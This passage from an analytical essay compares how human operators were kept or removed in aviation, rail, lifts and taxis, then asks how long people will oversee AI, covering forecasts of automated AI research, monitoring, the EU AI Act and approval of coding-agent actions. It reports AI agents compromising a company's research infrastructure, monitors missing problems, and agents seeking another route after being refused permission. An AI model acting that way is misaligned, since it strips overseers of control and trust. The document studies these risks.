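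Among reported near misses in which a three-person crew saw the other aircraft in time to avoid it, the third member saw it first in 37 per cent of cases. Yet having a third member did not measurably improve the safety record. Counts of rescues can overstate what a post contributes, because without the third member, someone else might have spotted the danger a moment later or not been distracted in the first place.

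The panel unanimously found that a crew of two pilots was safe for the larger DC-9 and potentially safe for the new Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310. Eastern Airlines had agreed under union pressure to fly the 757 with a crew of three, but the aircraft entered service with two. By 1989, even a new version of the 747 needed only two.

Two-pilot jets had by then made more than 19 million departures, so the panel had a record to examine. Without the engineer, the cockpit still had two people who could check each other and take over if one fell ill. Airlines had cut navigators in much the same way, once pilots could read their position from an instrument. Merchant ships lost their radio officers in the 1990s, when a new distress system let deck officers send an alert without Morse code. In all three jobs, equipment took over most of the specialist's work and the rest of the crew did what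 was left.

### Lift operators

Lift operators started and stopped the car with a lever, lined it up with the floor and worked the doors. Push-button lifts existed by the 1890s, but large buildings kept operators for another half-century. Engineers had already dealt with the worst dangers by adding a brake that gripped the guide rails if the rope failed and interlocks that kept the car from moving while a door was open. Coordinating several lifts in a busy office building was harder, and automatic systems that did it well arrived around 1950.

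In September 1945 about 15,000 lift operators and other building workers in New York went on strike, and for several days many office staff could not get to work. The strike gave owners another reason to buy automatic lifts, which became common in new offices during the 1950s. Manufacturers fitted emergency telephones and stop buttons, partly to reassure passengers. A stuck lift is seldom dangerous, so passengers can wait half an hour for a mechanic to free them.

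Automation rarely eliminates an occupation completely. The economist James Bessen examined about 270 occupations in the 1950 US census and found only one, lift operator, that had vanished by 2010 largely because of automation.

### Metro drivers

The first driverless metro line opened in Kobe, Japan, in 1981, and no city that adopted such a line had gone back to drivers by 2018, according to Railway Technology. Fences and tunnels keep other traffic off the track, and doors along the platform edge keep passengers off it. Software has taken over the driver's job, including stopping the train if something goes wrong. People still hold authority over the service, and staff in a control room watch the whole line and can send someone to a stranded train.

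Paris showed that a city could convert an old line without closing it for long. Line 1 opened in 1900 and was the busiest on the network. Île-de-France Mobilités' *L'opération d'automatisation de la ligne 1* (2012) dates the project's approval to 2004 and the start of heavy construction to 2007. Engineers could work for about three hours a night. From 3 November 2011 driverless trains shared the track with trains that had drivers, and by the end of 2012 all were driverless. According to ALAMYS (2012), the new system had to be better than a driver at every safety task, so the engineers first had to list those tasks, and they had to use formal proof to get the safety software approved.

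Paris metro drivers were a powerful group. *Conducteur electrique*, a French study, describes them as central to labour relations at RATP, the metro's operator, since the war. RATP moved Line 1's drivers to other lines and jobs instead of dismissing them. It could do this because one line is a small part of the network and drivers retire every year.

*London set to bite bullet on driverless tubes* (Local Transport Today, December 2011) predicted that London would follow with driverless trains, but Underground trains still have drivers. On the Victoria line, trains have driven themselves between stations since 1968, while a person in the cab closes the doors and presses the start buttons. London's unions have threatened to strike over driverless trains. Many of the tunnels also leave passengers little room to escape, and most platforms have no platform-edge doors, so conversion would be expensive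 even if the unions agreed.

Driverless lines totalled 1,686 km in 2023, only 9 per cent of the world's metro network, according to Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030*. It is much easier to leave drivers out of a new line than to remove them from an old one, though conversions continue. UITP's *Complex Metro Projects* (2026) describes one on Madrid's Line 6.

### One pilot in the airline cockpit

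Between 2019 and 2022, Airbus and Dassault asked the European regulator EASA to allow one pilot to rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. Travel Tomorrow reported that such flights might begin in 2027 or 2028. That is now very unlikely, because a study for EASA by Dutch and German research centres concluded that nobody could currently show that the arrangement was as safe as having two pilots at the controls (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025, *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*).

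The study assumed that a pilot might be alone for 150 minutes. These were the main problems:

- **Illness.** In one simulation, a colleague took 90 seconds on average to notice that a pilot was incapacitated. Existing sensors are slower and less accurate, especially when the pilot is only partly impaired.
- **Waking up.** A pilot's thinking can be impaired for up to 35 minutes after sleep. In the simulator, most crews struggled to keep the woken pilot out of decisions for even 15.
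- **Loss of cabin pressure.** At 35,000 feet people stay alert for only 15 to 30 seconds without oxygen, and the resting pilot would have to wake up and put on a mask in that time.
- **Checking.** One pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned.
- **Toilet breaks.** Pilots go on average a little over two hours between visits.

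The study shows that the case for safety has not been made, but it doesn't rule one out, because the manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned safeguards. The experiments were also small, and one found no effect of sleepiness on crew performance.

Rutten and colleagues expected little economic benefit. Long flights already carry extra pilots so that each can rest. An airline would save money if two pilots could do the work of three, but the study assumed that limits on pilots' working hours would not change. Unions still see the plan as cost-cutting. On 6 December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined a pilots' campaign against it, with a mandate from unions representing nearly 16.5 million workers, according to the ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*.

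EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). It considers flying with a single pilot for the whole flight "not foreseeable in the next decade", according to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*. The agency has shifted its attention to "smart cockpit" technology and requirements for AI that assists pilots.

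American regulators have become stricter about much smaller aircraft. In September 2026 the FAA withdrew exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation jets designed for two. *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026) quotes the agency on "widespread noncompliance" with the training conditions. The problem may therefore be poor training more than flying alone, but it shows how a safety case that depends on special training can fail in practice.

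### Driverless taxis

Waymo, a sister company of Google, is the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States. It had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It operated in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In September it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, according to the state regulator's data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

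In a 2025 study of 56.7 million miles, Waymo's researchers found that its cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on comparable roads. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that the company now covers 50 million miles every quarter and that its latest figures show the advantage holding as the fleet grows. These results call for some caution because nearly half of the miles in California are now driven empty, and a crash can injure fewer people when the car has no passengers.

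Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare, but the comparison is feasible. Americans suffer about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing that a fleet does no worse takes

3 ÷ (1.2 per 100 million miles) = 250 million miles

without a death, or five quarters at Waymo's present rate. At 30 mph that is about 8 million hours, compared with the 3 billion needed to demonstrate the strictest aviation target. Driverless cars are easier to justify partly because human drivers set a much lower standard. American law also asks for less evidence in advance, since no federal agency has to approve driving software before a company uses it.

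Waymo's driverless taxis still use remote staff. When a car meets an unclear situation, such as a closed road, it can request advice from a person, but the car keeps control of the steering and brakes. Each adviser can serve many cars as long as they don't all need help at once. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and so many cars requested confirmation that answers were delayed and stationary taxis blocked junctions. A 2023 accident in the same city, involving a taxi from the rival company Cruise, showed a different problem with how driverless cars stop. The taxi hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged the person about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permit, and its owner, General Motors, later gave up on driverless taxis.

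### The cases side by side

The entries below are judgements, and several are debatable. "Certifiable logic" means that engineers can fully specify what the machine must do. The last column compares the saving from removing a post with the cost of the service.

| Job | Environment | Safe stop | Time to react | Certifiable logic | Liability settled | Unions | Saving per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
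| **Removed** | | | | | | | |
| Flight engineer | Open | No | Seconds to minutes | Mostly | Yes | Strong | Medium |
| Lift operator | Closed | Yes | Seconds | Yes | Yes | Strong in some cities | High |
| Metro driver | Closed | Yes | Seconds | Yes | Yes | Strong | Medium |
| Taxi driver | Open, but mapped | Usually | Seconds or less | No | Mostly | Weak | High |
| **Undecided** | | | | | | | |
| Second airline pilot in cruise | Open | No | Seconds to minutes | Partly | Mostly | Strong | Low under present rules |
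| **Kept** | | | | | | | |
| Air traffic controller | Open | No | Seconds to minutes | No | Mostly | Strong | Low |
| Rail signaller | Mostly closed | Yes | Minutes | Only the interlocking | Yes | Strong | Low |
| Anaesthetist | Open | No | Minutes | No | Partly | Strong | High |
| Ship pilot | Open | Rarely in a channel | Minutes | No | Mostly | Strong | Low |

Union strength does little to distinguish the jobs that disappeared from those that survived, since only taxi drivers clearly had weak union power. Liability is no better a guide, and jobs that allowed more time to react were not easier to eliminate. The potential savings from eliminating a job match the pattern fairly well, except for anaesthetists, who are expensive to employ but have not been replaced.

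One proposal is that a job disappears if its environment is bounded and the process can stop safely. Lifts and metros meet both conditions. Taxis do not meet the first, because people on city streets move unpredictably, although Waymo does choose where its cars may drive. The safe stop therefore seems to matter more than the bounded environment.

Two jobs do not fit the rule that operators disappear where the process can stop safely. Airlines removed the flight engineer even though an airliner cannot stop in the air, because two pilots remained. Signallers remain even though trains can stop, because much of their ordinary work still needs a person and a stopped railway strands thousands of passengers. A better rule would be that an employer can remove an operator once machines do the ordinary work, provided that the process can stop safely or someone else on the spot can take over the rest.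 This also fits ship pilots, whom many ports already do without when the master knows the harbour. It suggests why the second airline pilot is much harder to remove than the engineer was, since the only other pilot would be asleep.

This rule was written to fit the cases, however, and so few cases are easy to fit. If every entry for the eight decided cases were a yes or no chosen by coin toss, the chance that at least one of the seven columns would perfectly separate removed jobs from kept ones would be about 5 per cent. Allowing rules that join two columns with "and" or "or" raises that chance to as much as 26 per cent. Adding navigators and radio officers would not strengthen the evidence much, because they left for nearly the same reason as flight engineers.

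Which jobs count as having disappeared also depends on the date of the comparison. In 1940, more than forty years after the push-button lift appeared, lift operation would still have counted as a job that survived.

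## Whether the record of these jobs applies to advanced AI

The history of air traffic control, signalling, anaesthesia and piloting is an obvious place to look for a forecast about artificial intelligence. If people kept authority over aircraft and patients through half a century of better machines, perhaps they will keep it over advanced AI for as long. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. People kept these jobs even though capable machines were available.
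2. The causes were general, and not peculiar to the four jobs or their period.
3. The same causes act on advanced AI.
4. People will therefore stay in charge of AI for a long time.

The argument from these jobs applies fairly well to AI introduced into an existing control room, but poorly to AI that does AI research, where the forecasters who expect the fastest change think that change will begin.

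### Were the machines capable, and the causes general?

The first premise is mostly false, because nobody has yet offered a machine that could do any of the four jobs in full. Hawk, the program that took a controllers' training course, failed it on safety as recently as August 2025, and no dosing machine can open a blocked airway. The record mostly shows people keeping work that machines could not do, so it gives little reason to think they would keep a job once a machine could do it.

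London Underground drivers are a better example for the premise. A Paris metro line that opened in 1900 now runs without drivers, so machines can evidently do the whole job, yet London's trains still have drivers. Even in this case, much of the reason is that converting London's tunnels and platforms would be expensive.

The second premise is about half right. One cause, the difficulty of proving a very low failure rate by testing, applies to any machine. Other causes were physical constraints of the job. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and the FAA had to replace AERA's computers while the system they belonged to kept running. A company that wants an AI model to write code or design experiments has neither problem, since it can put a new model to work within days and switch it off if it misbehaves.

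### The case for slow change

The best-known argument that AI will spread slowly is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around it. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people must then change how they work before the products make much difference. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this last stage to be slowest where errors are dangerous. They point out that organisations' software for high-stakes predictions about people mostly relies on decades-old statistical methods. They also expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of human work, which is close to the conclusion of the argument from precedent.

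One of their examples is a tool from the health-records company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it at one hospital system. This is good evidence that test results poorly predict performance in use, but weaker evidence that adoption is slow, because hundreds of hospitals were already using the tool. A hospital could switch it on within its existing records software, and a doctor still made every decision, so nobody demanded the kind of proof that an unattended machine would need.

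Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint essay with members of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built "strong AGI", roughly a system that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. They also agreed that AI would not be normal if such a system were in use soon. They therefore disagree more about how soon AI can do almost everything than about how control rooms adopt new equipment. The timing depends largely on whether AI speeds up its own development.

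### The case for rapid automation of AI research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much research the company delegates to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. In October its agents completed 46 per cent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. The researchers interviewed still criticised the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind the GPT-6 Astra model, but said an agent had helped produce key insights for its successor.

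METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying the AI company Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the main basis for the AI Futures Project's new forecasts. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at 1.9 times the historical rate, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the historical rate. The pace would rise further if the faster research produced AI systems that were better at research.

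*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used the figure of 1.7 to forecast a "Superhuman AI Researcher", defined roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
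| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up gained per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

All the forecasters in the group now think this point will probably come in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

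The agreement among the five methods means less than the table suggests, because they share assumptions and much of their evidence. METR's estimate is also uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. On the same calculation, AI would then be responsible for a pace of only about 1.3. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative.

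The group's forecasts have also shifted a good deal. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved one forecaster's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change, and even the group's most aggressive model then gave less than a 4 per cent chance of the speed-up they inferred in November. Their record is better than those swings might suggest, though. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. At the later figure, the scenario was about a third too fast, which is still much closer than a forecast of nothing unusual.

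Small choices in extrapolation also change the forecast. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic's model, Claude, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. If the share keeps rising by about four percentage points a month, it will reach 100 per cent in early 2028. If it follows an S-shaped curve that started at 1 per cent, it will pass 99 per cent around the middle of 2027. People would still be supervising the work at either date, because Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task when it does most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. In the terms used for the four jobs, the human share of tasks would have fallen sharply while people kept final authority.

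The definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher has the same gap. It compares AI alone with people alone, but a company chooses between AI alone and AI with people. A company could reach the milestone and still employ researchers, either because they add something or because it wants a person in charge.

### Do the same causes act on AI research?

Whether the third premise holds depends on where the AI works. The five explanations for why operators persisted apply with little change to AI in a control room, but most apply only weakly to AI inside an AI company.

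| Explanation | AI in an air traffic control room | AI doing AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | A regulator must approve it | No licensing body approves it |
| Liability | Someone else's passengers are at risk | Most failures cost the developer first |
| Rare events | Aircraft cannot stop | Work can usually stop |
| Labour politics | Organised controllers | The researchers delegate the work themselves |
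| Savings | Mostly go to airlines and passengers | Go to the company that pays |

The last row may matter most. The FAA would have paid for AERA while others benefited, but an AI company keeps its own gains and spends accordingly. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. In a survey of 101 people there, the median respondent said they would hypothetically trade 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

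AI research also meets the condition that best separated the jobs that disappeared from those that survived. Once machines did the ordinary work, employers could remove operators if the process could stop safely or someone else could take over. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes such a stop. On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service used for training after it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it kept some training paused for two weeks. Unlike shutting down an aircraft in flight, this put no passengers at risk. By this rule, the record of the older jobs predicts that AI research will lose its operators fairly easily, contrary to the argument from precedent.

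However, the stop came after the compromise. Stopping a metro train protects the passengers, but an agent's effects on other systems remain after it is switched off. A safe stop therefore helps only if a person or another machine notices the problem in time.

Outside checks on advanced AI lack the force of certification. Anthropic set its own early-warning threshold for risks from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. An aviation regulator that doubted an applicant's evidence could keep the product out of service, whereas METR could only publish its doubts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement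 is also becoming harder. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing figures on AI-led research and on how well people oversee agents, and giving outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. These steps would improve the evidence but would not give outsiders a veto.

People could also stay in charge because companies or governments decide that they should. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that developers must avoid self-improvement without human oversight. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Lifland and colleagues want a pause followed by an international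 agreement. If these efforts succeed, Lifland and colleagues' forecast of 2027 will remain untested, since it assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. But companies or governments would have to create the obstacles to automation that air traffic control already had.

### Overseeing AI that outpaces its supervisors

Unlike narrow automation such as Britain's Automatic Route Setting, current AI can often handle situations nobody programmed it for. This weakens the rare-events explanation but does not remove it, because AI's abilities remain uneven. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes models that perform like experts on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. A supervisor who expects trouble on the hard tasks may therefore miss failures on the simple ones.

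AI can also do the supervising. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a typical arrangement in which one AI agent reviews another's actions and written reasoning. People then look only at what the monitor flags. This could remove the boredom that Fitts worried about in 1951, since software does not tire. But like any automatic overseer, the monitor may miss the same problems as the agent it reviews.

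The speed and volume of AI agents' work leave people little time to check it. OpenAI's agents averaged about 46 hours of work per researcher per day, or 5.7 eight-hour workdays. A researcher who spent eight hours a day only checking that work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it. An air traffic control room that showed controllers only a sixth of the traffic would be unacceptable, though most research errors are less urgent than a conflict between aircraft.

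Researchers still get plenty of practice at stepping in, because agents fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. If agents succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time, someone who delegated ten tasks a day would see a failure only once every 100 working days on average. Bainbridge's argument about lost skills would then apply fully, and so would the findings of the experiments in which people stopped checking a machine that was usually right.

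Monitoring AI systems may be getting less reliable. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested new models before their release and found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected. Nothing comparable happened in the four older jobs. For example, radar did not become worse at showing where aircraft were as the aircraft improved.

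Work that the overseer cannot understand is also a problem, but an easier one to solve when a machine can check the result. On 7 October, the day after releasing a large set of AI-generated mathematics, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Many of the results came with formal versions that a proof checker can verify, whether or not a person can follow them. Most decisions about how to train an AI system have no such checker, so a supervisor who cannot follow the reasoning has to rely on another AI's opinion or wait for the outcome.

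### Two forecasting errors and a base rate

People have persisted in these jobs so far, but the reasons they were kept may no longer apply in the future. Someone who ignored that possibility in 1940 would have wrongly expected lift operators to keep their jobs. People also don't necessarily leave a job as soon as a machine can do the work. United Airlines flew its Boeing 737s with a third crew member until 1981, although the FAA had approved the aircraft for two pilots in 1967.

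Base rates, the frequencies with which something happened in similar cases, look like a neutral way to avoid both errors. They depend heavily on which cases count as similar. Suppose a forecaster starts with no view about the chance that people keep a job, and counts how many jobs in some comparison class kept them. A standard estimate for the next case, Laplace's rule of succession, is

(jobs kept + 1) ÷ (jobs in the class + 2)

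The table classifies the cases already described. The last class consists of lift operators, metro drivers, taxi drivers and signallers, whose work can usually stop safely.

| Comparison class | Jobs kept | Jobs in class | Chance that people stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations in the 1950 US census | 269 | 270 | 99% |
| The four jobs | 4 | 4 | 83% |
| All eight decided cases | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| Those of the eight that can usually stop safely | 1 | 4 | 33% |

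Every row uses the same formula, so the choice of class alone changes the estimate from near certainty to one in three. The census figure is high partly because an occupation counts as surviving even if machines do most of its tasks. The four jobs are a biased sample because they are of interest only because people still do them. The last class is so small that adding one more surviving job would raise its figure to 43 per cent.

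For AI that would replace air traffic controllers, the four jobs are the natural reference class despite that bias, because the regulator, the equipment and the aircraft are the same. A forecaster could reasonably expect controllers to hold final authority well into the 2030s. For AI research, where the human share of tasks is already falling fast, the jobs with a safe stop are a better fit. But none of the reference classes includes a machine that helped to design its successor, so even the best fit is weak evidence of how long people will keep the final decision in AI research.

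## Which oversight of AI is likely to stay human

The law reserves some decisions about AI for people, who will probably keep making them for years. This secures nominal oversight, in which someone is formally in charge. For oversight to be effective, that person must also be able to detect and correct the machine's errors in time, and the forces that kept operators in older jobs do little to guarantee this ability.

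### What the law requires

The broadest rule is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or marks exams, as well as safety components in some products. The overseer must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
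- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system in a safe state

When a system identifies someone remotely from a face or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Police and border forces can be exempt if lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate.

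Employers must also assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, but the Act sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty to make overseers aware of over-reliance is hard to enforce and does not address design and working conditions as causes. For example, a supplier could warn about over-reliance in the manual while an employer gives the overseer 300 cases a day.

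Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to cover many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but days earlier *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

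Lawmakers blamed the delay partly on missing technical standards. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments mainly provided more time.

Under American medical-device law, the possibility of human review can take the place of testing. A 2016 act exempts software that advises a doctor from FDA regulation if the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice, though software that analyses medical images does not qualify. Software that works without a doctor must be shown to work. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading them. In a trial with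 900 patients, it correctly identified 87 per cent of those with more than mild disease and 90 per cent of those without. Developers therefore have a reason to include a doctor, whether or not the doctor reviews the software's advice in practice.

The AI Act does not cover military systems, so human control of nuclear weapons depends on national policy and political statements. In 2022 the United States said it would keep a person "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use these weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These statements include no means of verification and leave open how far software may be used to analyze warnings of an attack.

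The warning analysis matters because a leader might have only minutes to decide. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles, and because ground radar showed nothing. The human check worked because Petrov had evidence from outside the system that raised the alarm. A president whose satellite data, radar data and intelligence summary had all passed through the same AI model would still have the authority to reject a warning, but would be less able to tell whether it was false.

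### Green's criticism and the replies

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Green argues that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies assign to them, and that the policies then do harm by making faulty algorithms look acceptable and letting agencies and their suppliers avoid responsibility. The overseer may become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for the failures of a system they had little control over.

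Some evidence supports both parts of the argument. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results where people were better than the AI and worsen them where the AI was better, so adding a person may help less as AI improves. Research summarised in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) suggests that involving a person increases uptake of AI but may reduce accuracy, which is roughly what Green fears.

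Average accuracy may be the wrong test for a safeguard, because an overseer who spoils a few good decisions could still be worth having if they occasionally prevent a disaster. But this argument depends on overseers actually preventing disasters, and evidence that they do is scarce even in aviation.

Another reply is that bad oversight should be improved. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions: the overseer must have the power to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, be in control of their own actions, and want to reduce the risk. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* also defends human oversight as necessary, but criticises the AI Act's assumptions about human judgement. Green might accept the four conditions and ask who checks that an agency meets them. People may also want a human to hear their appeal against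 a decision, even if that person is no more accurate than the software.

Green proposes that an agency should first justify using an algorithm, with evidence that any human oversight works, and then submit the justification to public review. The reviewers could also be short of time or expertise, but they would decide once per system, while an overseer might decide 100,000 cases a year. People can still oversee AI well when they have few decisions to make, but not when they have so many.

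### Approving single actions in licensed fields

Certification, liability and professional power all favour keeping a licensed person to approve each prescription or treatment. The number of cases is often manageable, since a doctor can spend several minutes on a difficult one. But time alone does not make the check effective, as the radiologists misled by wrong AI advice showed. An anaesthetist who can see the patient has evidence that the dosing software lacks, whereas a doctor who reads only the software's summary has little basis for disagreeing with it. The FAA staff who validate SMART's recommendations may be in either position, depending on what else they can see.

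Regulators have started to let AI do some narrow tasks without a person approving each result. IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease, has worked without a specialist reading the images since 2018, and its maker carries malpractice insurance for it. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which Doctronic's software renews some routine prescriptions. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and after that the software renews prescriptions in that class without a doctor's approval. Both tasks are repetitive and easy to define, and a patient with a worrying result still goes to a doctor.

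### Watching agents as they run

AI agents that write code have usually asked their users for permission before risky steps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most requests are harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and swapped one request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. It gave the same commands to an automated check. The published totals imply this breakdown:

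| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the software caught 89 per cent. Using both would have raised the total only to 89.6 per cent. Testers caught 6 of the 116 commands the software missed, but would have caught about 16 if they had done as well on these as on the full set. A safety case that multiplies the two failure rates therefore underestimates how many dangerous commands get past both. Testers also got worse as a session went on, refusing about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 per cent after 50 requests.

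Anthropic sells the product, and the testers were not protecting their own projects, so real users may do better. But other evidence suggests that users often don't look closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file-related incidents and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the approval request did not make the action's effect clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, and that an agent refused permission may try another way to get the same result.

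None of the five explanations gives much reason to expect this role to last. No regulator requires the approvals, and each one takes up the user's time. In August Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on several subscription plans, though it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Liability may keep people reviewing those changes at companies where an outage costs millions.

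### Reviewing AI-written code and research

A reviewer has more time than someone watching an agent, but the amount to review is growing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compared open-source AI projects from 224 organisations in early 2024, before coding agents were common, and in the second quarter of 2026, leaving out accounts that submit changes in bulk. People still formally reviewed about 80 per cent of changes with no detectable AI use, and a somewhat smaller share of those with it. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46 per cent of the earlier rate for changes without detected AI use and 36 per cent for the others.

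Over the same period, the typical regular contributor's output of code rose to 2.83 times its old level. Multiplying that by 0.36 or 0.46 gives 1.0 or 1.3, so the total number of comments has probably stayed level or grown a little. Reviewers seem to be doing about the same amount of work, spread over nearly three times as much code. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, because automated tools may now catch the simple mistakes first. Even so, the record of who approved each change would show almost none of the decline in comments relative to code.

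Inside the leading companies the change may have gone further. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which gives the company a reason to do less of it. Certification does not apply, and a company that decides to drop review keeps the savings. The best remaining argument for review is that, in rare cases, a subtle flaw could pass unnoticed into a trained model and be expensive to remove.

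Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick important pieces of work and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If they failed, any release that depends on the work would be blocked until they can explain it. Unlike a signature, this would test understanding directly. No company has tried it, and a company racing its competitors would be tempted to lower the pass mark.

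### Deciding to release a model

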